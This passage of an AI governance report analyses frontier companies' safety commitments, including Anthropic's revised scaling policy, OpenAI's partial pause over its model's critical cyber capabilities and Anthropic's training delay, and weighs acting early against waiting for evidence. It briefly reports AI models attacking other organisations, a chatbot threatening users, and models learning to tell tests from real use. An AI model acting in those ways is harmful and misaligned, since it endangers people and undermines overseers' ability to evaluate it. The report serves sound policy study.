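| Safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 | At least ASL-3, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states (RAND's Security Level 4) | Expected of Anthropic at a higher tier | Recommendation for the industry |
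| Automated AI research | Anthropic would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | The industry should make a "strong argument"; Anthropic will pursue the goals in its roadmap |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead |

The new policy also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and risk reports. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. In the risk reports, it must explain why it decided to go ahead with its models. If one reason is that its model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

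This greatly reduced what Anthropic would have to do after crossing a threshold. When the company declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the main duty version 3.0 had attached to that threshold was to pursue goals the company had set for itself.

### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic blamed a combination of three problems: the evidence about its models was too ambiguous to persuade others, US politics had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. In 2023 it had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed the hardest safeguards. It considered defining those safeguards so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

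The company also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. It added that the threat of a pause had given it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used an escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly, because relying on an escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk its models added. They also value the risk reports, since no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

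Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will probably face less trouble if it admits to a high risk in a report and justifies the release anyway. Other companies may also weaken their own policies without publishing anything comparable in return. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much. For example, it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

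### The charge of broken promises

Critics say that people relied on the old promise, and Mowshowitz collects their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy bound the company. One employee, Evan Hubinger, had publicly rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear, quoting the policy's statement that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and that he had not claimed they would never change.

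Not all the critics want Anthropic to restore the old policy. Habryka thinks it was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than breaking the promise quietly just before a release. Both think Anthropic gained support from people who believed the commitment was firm, and that its new commitments deserve less trust as a result.

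The critics have the stronger case here, because version 3.0 did much more than make an existing condition more prominent. Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed amendments and had an escape clause. But the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but still assumed that somebody else would get there first. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends for everyone.

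Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for a long time when doing so significantly hurt the company. Two events later in 2026 showed what companies were willing to do to keep their commitments.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, even during development. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI was pausing some work and slowing the model down. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the pause covered only part of the internal work and was meant to give OpenAI time to add stricter safeguards.

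OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without needing human guidance at every stage. No earlier OpenAI model had received this rating.

The safeguards covered both the company's own use of the model and the public's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure its research environments, do more alignment research and expand its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. OpenAI was also responding to the July incident in which its models attacked other organisations. For the public release, only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit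 access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

GPT-6 Astra was out by 4 September, about four weeks after the pause began. In November, OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber, and expanded access for trusted defenders.

The commitment affected OpenAI's actions. The company acted when it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, without waiting for proof, and it restricted a product it could have sold more freely. But it also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but neither organisation could stop the release. The commitment was also relatively easy to keep, because OpenAI could prepare the safeguards in weeks.

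### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

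The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its automated research threshold, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and version 3.0 did not require it. The company had dropped its promise to pause and then chose a short delay anyway, so a developer can slow down without a written commitment to do so. However, outsiders could not have counted on the delay, and they have no agreed standard for deciding whether it should end in January.

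Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, it would delay the arrival of dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

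Whether the delay is useful therefore depends on who needs the time. It gives Anthropic's security team at least six more weeks before the new weights exist, but gives a government that is training inspectors two or three days. For the five-year measure in the running example, with a 5% yearly chance of a crossing around the time the measure is ready, three more days are worth about 0.04 units (0.05 × 3/365 × 100).

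Anthropic is also trying a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout the coming acceleration would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by an estimated two months or so and the second by three and a half to five months.

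*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effects are limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day rule to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

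So far, companies have accepted delays of weeks, either to keep a commitment or voluntarily, while Anthropic withdrew a commitment that might have required a pause of years. There are too few cases to establish a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect when companies are only a few months apart.

### Why companies break promises they want to keep

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure can affect even companies that would all prefer to slow down.

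Suppose two companies have each promised to pause until a safeguard is ready. If both pause or both go ahead, each earns 10 units. If only one pauses, it earns 4 and its competitor earns 16. Each company that goes ahead without the safeguard also creates a danger that reduces each company's earnings by 4 units on average.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 12 |
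| **A breaks its promise** | A gets 12, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 units by breaking its promise, and the same is true for B. If both therefore break their promises, each ends up with 2 units instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table also leaves out the danger to everyone else, whom neither company has to compensate.

The result depends on how dangerous the companies think it is to go ahead. If each unsafe project did 7 units of harm to each company instead of 4, a company that broke its promise would gain 6 units in extra earnings and lose 7, so each would pause even if the other did not. Ambiguous evidence makes it easier for a company to believe the lower figure.

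A company with a lead can pause briefly without losing it. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A US developer could pause for six weeks and still be ahead, but not for the years that the strongest security might take to put in place.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

In their 2012 paper *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to avoid a catastrophe when they don't know where the threshold is. They had 400 participants play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution,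 but they were free to break their pledges.

Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. For the other half, it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. When it was uncertain, 16 of 20 contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain in some groups, but those groups still cooperated.

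The players' incentives explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, each player's fair share is 15 chips, which costs €6. A player who expects the others to give their shares would lose €15 by holding back, so contributing pays. With an uncertain threshold, each extra chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the group gains from a purchase that loses money for the player who makes it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

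In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that groups often succeeded when it was narrow but almost always failed when it was wide. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips (15/0.95). Research that narrows a range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not be enough to make players cooperate.

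The players were uncertain how much they had to contribute to meet the threshold. The game didn't test uncertainty about dates, so it is not evidence that people stop cooperating when they don't know when a threshold will be crossed. Companies that agreed exactly which capability was dangerous, but not when they would reach it, would be more like the groups that knew the threshold. Companies are more like the uncertain groups when they don't know how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work is enough to prevent one.

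The setting also differs from AI development in that ten equal players made one decision for small sums. AI companies are unequal, and they face the same competitors repeatedly, which gives them more chances to reward or punish each other. But one AI company can cross a dangerous threshold alone, however careful the others are.

Companies could agree on a precise line, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, even though the real danger has no precise threshold. This would make it obvious who had broken the agreement. It would not fully recreate the known-threshold game, because going just over the line doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. Somebody would have to penalize the companies that crossed it.

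### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A precise trigger can also fail, as one did in the World Bank's pandemic bonds. In 2017 the bank sold investors $320 million of bonds that paid high interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of the investors' money would go to poor countries. With related contracts, the scheme offered up to $425 million of cover.

One condition required a disease to cause at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but never met it, so the bonds paid nothing. For COVID-19, the conditions included a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak and a calculation of how fast cases were growing. The trigger was not met until mid-April 2020, about 11 weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The bonds and contracts then paid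 64 countries a total of about $196 million, or roughly $3 million each.

The investors met their obligations, and they could not have refused because the bank already held the money. The problem was the trigger, which protected investors so well against false alarms that help came late. The same programme had a separate cash fund with looser conditions, which paid out about $60 million for the Ebola outbreak while the bonds paid nothing. An AI commitment could have the same structure, with an early payment that requires only a warning sign and a larger one that requires firm evidence.

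### Comparing the remedies

A law can remove the reward for breaking a promise. In the example with two companies, a fine of 3 units would be enough, because a company gains only 2 by breaking its promise. If regulators caught only half of violations, the fine would have to be above 4. A law also covers companies that never promised anything. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and thinks a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Lifland supports giving governments that power but expects disputes about what counts as acceptable risk, and thinks limits on the computing power used for AI research are more promising. Such limits would also give companies a clearer rule to follow.

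A law that only makes companies follow their own published policies, as California's does, is weaker than one that sets the requirements itself. A company can amend its policy before its most demanding commitments apply, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to promise less in the first place.

Outside verification makes it harder to hide a broken promise. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company. But an evaluator who can only report a violation needs someone else to act on it. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, makes this objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that supervisors influence banks because the government can punish them. In the example, verification without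 a penalty changes the payoffs only through damage to a company's reputation.

Companies could also set aside a deposit of 3 units each, which they would forfeit if they broke their promise. This would work like the fine, without the wait for a legislature to act. In practice, the deposit would have to exceed what a company could gain by getting ahead. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares in November, which suggests that a voluntary deposit would be too small. The money would probably do more good if companies spent it early on safeguards, because this shortens the pause that a trigger would require and so makes the promise easier to keep.

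A reciprocal commitment binds each company only while the others keep theirs. Two companies then get 10 units each if they pause and 2 units each if they don't, so both prefer to pause. Suppose these payoffs are monthly and the pause is meant to last a year. A company that cheats gains an extra 2 units a month until its competitor notices and resumes work too. After that, it gets 8 units a month less than it would have during the pause. If the competitor notices after six months, the cheater gains 12 units and then loses 48 over the rest of the year. Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about nine and a half months, or if the head start is worth far more than the table assumes.

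Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the costs are comparable, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy this. But if every company starts with weak safeguards and waits for another to do more, the safeguards may all stay weak. Companies can avoid this problem if they start with the stronger safeguards and are allowed to relax them if a competitor is shown to have cheated.

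The leaders of several companies have at least shown interest in moving together. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal for slowing down. The employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because companies willing to pause still have no dependable way to check that their competitors have paused too.

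## Judging the argument that uncertain forecasts justify waiting

Safeguards, laws and pauses all impose burdens before anyone knows whether AI will cross the threshold that justifies them. Some politicians, investors and academics therefore want governments to wait for better evidence. They would mostly delay expensive or restrictive measures, and few of them want governments to do nothing.

### The case for waiting

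The main argument for waiting is that evidence will improve. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress reported that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. By November METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. A government that settled its policy in August would not have had that estimate.

Early rules may also target the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 US law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. AI rules may already have this problem. Several apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers now also improve models by giving them more computing power while they answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may make such thresholds less effective.

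Bad rules can be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock argue that barriers to nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because the alternatives polluted the air. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry that laws can lock in categories too soon. For example, a rule that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk would cover both a system that decides claims and one that only reads scanned forms.

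The costs of a rule are also more certain than its benefits. Companies pay for compliance as soon as the rule applies, but the harm it guards against might never have happened even without it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model of how one would occur. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

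Finally, failed predictions damage trust. Even Ord, who opposes waiting, writes in the Forethought essay that by 2035 people working on catastrophic AI risk may have lost much of their influence because the effects they warned about have not arrived.

### What the advocates of waiting support

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls for delay. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. But he objected to that particular bill, not to all early regulation. The newsletter Transformer quotes him as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he signed SB 53 a year after the veto.

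Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further and would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by seventeen academics, takes a milder position. It calls for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, but also for a blueprint that matches possible future conditions with policy responses. The newsletter Transformer notes that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. It argues that governments should require companies to write such commitments now, because a law started after a threshold is crossed could take another two years. It would not write specific thresholds into law yet, because too little is known about which capabilities to test for.

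Narayanan and Kapoor support many early measures. They want governments to fund research on risks, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and require transparency and incident reports. They consider these "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Their general strategy is resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, because it concentrates power and leaves society exposed if that one barrier fails.

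They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In their view, an intervention needs a stronger justification if it restricts activity because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted and regard US export controls on chips as a modest intervention. They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders now.

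Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will change the economy slowly gives little reason to delay such defences. They acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They also admit that the US government has done little to build resilience, and warn that continued neglect could force it to impose harsher and less effective restrictions. Their argument against early restrictions therefore also supports starting early on defences that take a long time to build.

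### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the problem as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful policies, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. That report makes no policy recommendations, so it can't be cited as support for either acting early or waiting.

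Its explanation of why evidence is slow nevertheless weakens the case for waiting, because time alone will not solve the problems behind the delay. Developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so outsiders can't afford to repeat the work. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use.

Several developers, including Anthropic, faced this dilemma with their models in 2025 and added safeguards against biological misuse without waiting for evidence of harm.

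*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, recommends working on some risks now and deferring work on others until there is more evidence about the capabilities involved. It accepts that precautions are more likely to backfire when there is little evidence behind them, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Deferring work relies on safety research speeding up alongside AI, so that researchers can foresee the deferred risks in time. If AI speeds up capabilities research much more than safety research, some of those risks could arrive before researchers foresee them.

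Ord's comparison with a town near a volcano helps to show which preparations can wait. The mayor can't ignore a 20% chance of an eruption, but doesn't need to evacuate the town today, because small earthquakes often give days or weeks of warning. The town does need instruments to detect those earthquakes and roads wide enough for everyone to leave, and it has to prepare these in advance because it can't build a road in a week. Ord expects AI to give less useful warning, so governments that wait would have only blunt and ineffective responses left.

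### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. A process rule is usually much less burdensome and can supply the missing evidence, so it is more useful when evidence is poor.

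They list 15 process measures, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI.

Without such rules, companies have a reason to avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone sue the company. Companies can also keep what they learn private. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes.

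A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Even with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight, it would have had about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row. Years of using AI without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence that models with new abilities are safe.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. In 1965 a doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is imperfect, because large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by then, whereas much of the evidence for the worst AI risks still comes from laboratory experiments, models and theory. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based AI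 policy did not list their ties to companies that regulation might affect. This is a reason to check the academics' claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action sometimes appeal to the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A much stronger version bans any activity that might be dangerous until its proponents prove that it is safe. The strong version would stop the development of transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since nobody can prove that it is safe.

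The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), mainly because precautions create risks too. Slow drug approval keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also keeps useful ones from patients. If governments must avoid every possible danger, the principle forbids them both to regulate and to do nothing. Sunstein thinks it seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. With AI, one person may think mainly of engineered diseases and another of the cures that a ban would delay.

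People who argue for waiting can make the same mistake in reverse. If they demand proof that a new rule will do more good than harm, but don't demand the same proof for a new model, they are applying the strong principle to laws instead of technology.

Sunstein still supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate. He argues that regulators should pay special attention to the worst case, while also considering the cost of their precautions and any new dangers they create.

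Winter and Bullock doubt that even a catastrophic worst case is enough to decide what to do about AI. They argue that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research if democracies stopped. They object less to the European Union's version of the precautionary principle, which compares the costs of regulating with the costs of failing to regulate. That comparison requires some estimate of how much warning there will be.

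### Calculating when to wait

Let q be the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to act on. Let p be the chance of a crossing that a protective measure would be ready for if work began now. The measure costs C and prevents a loss of L. Acting now costs C, whether or not the crossing comes. A planner who waits pays C if a crossing is coming and there is enough warning, and suffers L if it comes without enough warning. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

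qpC + (1 − q)pL

In the running example, C is 5 and L is 100. With p at 20%, waiting costs 20 − 19q on average. This is less than 5 only if q is above 15/19, or about 79%. In general, waiting is better when:

q > (pL − C) ÷ (p(L − C))

The table applies this formula to more expensive measures, with L still at 100.

| Cost of measure | q above which waiting is better, if p is 20% | q above which waiting is better, if p is 50% |
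|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 95% |
| 10 | 56% | 89% |
| 15 | 29% | 82% |
| 20 | 0% | 75% |
| 40 | 0% | 33% |

Waiting is hard to justify for a cheap measure but much easier for an expensive one. In the table, waiting on the 5-unit measure makes sense only with a very good chance of warning, whichever value of p is used. For the 40-unit measure, waiting is clearly better if p is 20%, but at 50% the answer depends on q. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities therefore matter most for the expensive measure. Someone who distrusts both estimates of p has good reason to hesitate over a pause, but not over a cheap safeguard.

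The value of q depends heavily on how long the measure takes. Suppose the warning is the first of two linked thresholds. In the earlier example, the first threshold came at least six months before the second 84% of the time, but almost never five years before. Waiting could make sense for a 5-unit safeguard that takes six months, but only if there is at least a 94% chance that people will recognise the warning and act on it immediately. For a five-year measure, q is close to zero, so waiting loses almost 20 units on average, four times as much as acting now.

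The best argument for waiting is that an early measure may be the wrong one. Suppose a measure chosen now has a 50% chance of being useless against the actual danger, while one chosen after a warning would certainly work. If the planner can still add the right measure when the warning comes, waiting is better only when q is above 53%. If the first measure prevents that, perhaps because legislators refuse to reopen the law, waiting is better whenever q is above 26%. Review dates and simple amendment procedures therefore make it safer to act early.

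A measure that nobody can withdraw may also keep costing money after it proves unnecessary. If the 5-unit measure costs another 10 units when no crossing occurs, acting now costs 13 units on average (5 + 0.8 × 10), and waiting is better if q is above 37%. But the loss from a crossing may be irreversible too. If L is 1,000 instead of 100 and the planner can withdraw the measure freely, waiting is better only if q is above 98%.

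A planner can also spend money to raise q. Winter and Bullock recommend a similar approach, which they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but hire experts, gather information and prepare flexible legal powers so they can regulate competently later. Suppose q is 50%, so that waiting costs 10.5 units on average and acting now costs 5. If spending 1 unit on preparation raises q to 90%, preparing and then waiting costs 3.9 units on average, less than either alternative.

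Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such preparation, even if most of it were wasted. The example doesn't support spending that much, because if the preparation cost more than 2.1 units, it would be cheaper to adopt the measure immediately. They also accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that governments may need to impose real restrictions if dangerous AI is imminent.

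### Five criteria for acting early

The Institute for Progress proposes five criteria for measures that governments could take before they know how dangerous automated AI research will be. The table applies them to a law requiring large developers to report safety incidents and explain how they manage the risks of automated research, and to an immediate halt to the training of more capable models in the United States. The verdicts are this report's own judgements.

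| Criterion | Disclosure rule | Development pause |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm | Yes, if it is limited to the riskiest research and incidents | No, because it also stops harmless training |
| Slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible | Yes | Yes, if companies can keep selling current models |
| Costs little, or has clear benefits, even if the risks prove unlikely | Yes, because the reports also reveal other dangers | No, because people lose the benefits of newer models |
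| Does not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Yes, if it covers every large developer | No, unless other countries pause too |
| Does not create a regulator that is likely to be misused | Probably, because officials receive information but can't block models | Doubtful, because officials must decide what training to allow |

The disclosure rule does well partly because it leaves most decisions with the companies. It would make a timely warning more likely, which raises q for every other measure, though it would not stop a dangerous project. It could still fail the first criterion if legislators wrote it so broadly that companies had to report every minor fault.

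A narrower pause would be better than a general one. The Institute for Progress suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to be dangerous. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, to defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would have few drawbacks if no company reached the thresholds, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. Cautious countries could still fall behind if others ignored the thresholds. The institute does not think automation is advanced enough yet to justify such a slowdown, but it wants the government to write the guidelines now.

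A pause that fails these criteria could still be the right decision. The institute designed them for preparing under uncertainty, and the third rules out most expensive measures however likely the danger is. Suppose a pause costs 40 units, a crossing has a 50% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, and the chance of enough warning is only 20%. Waiting, then pausing if the warning comes, costs 44 units on average, so a planner who trusted those figures should choose to pause now.
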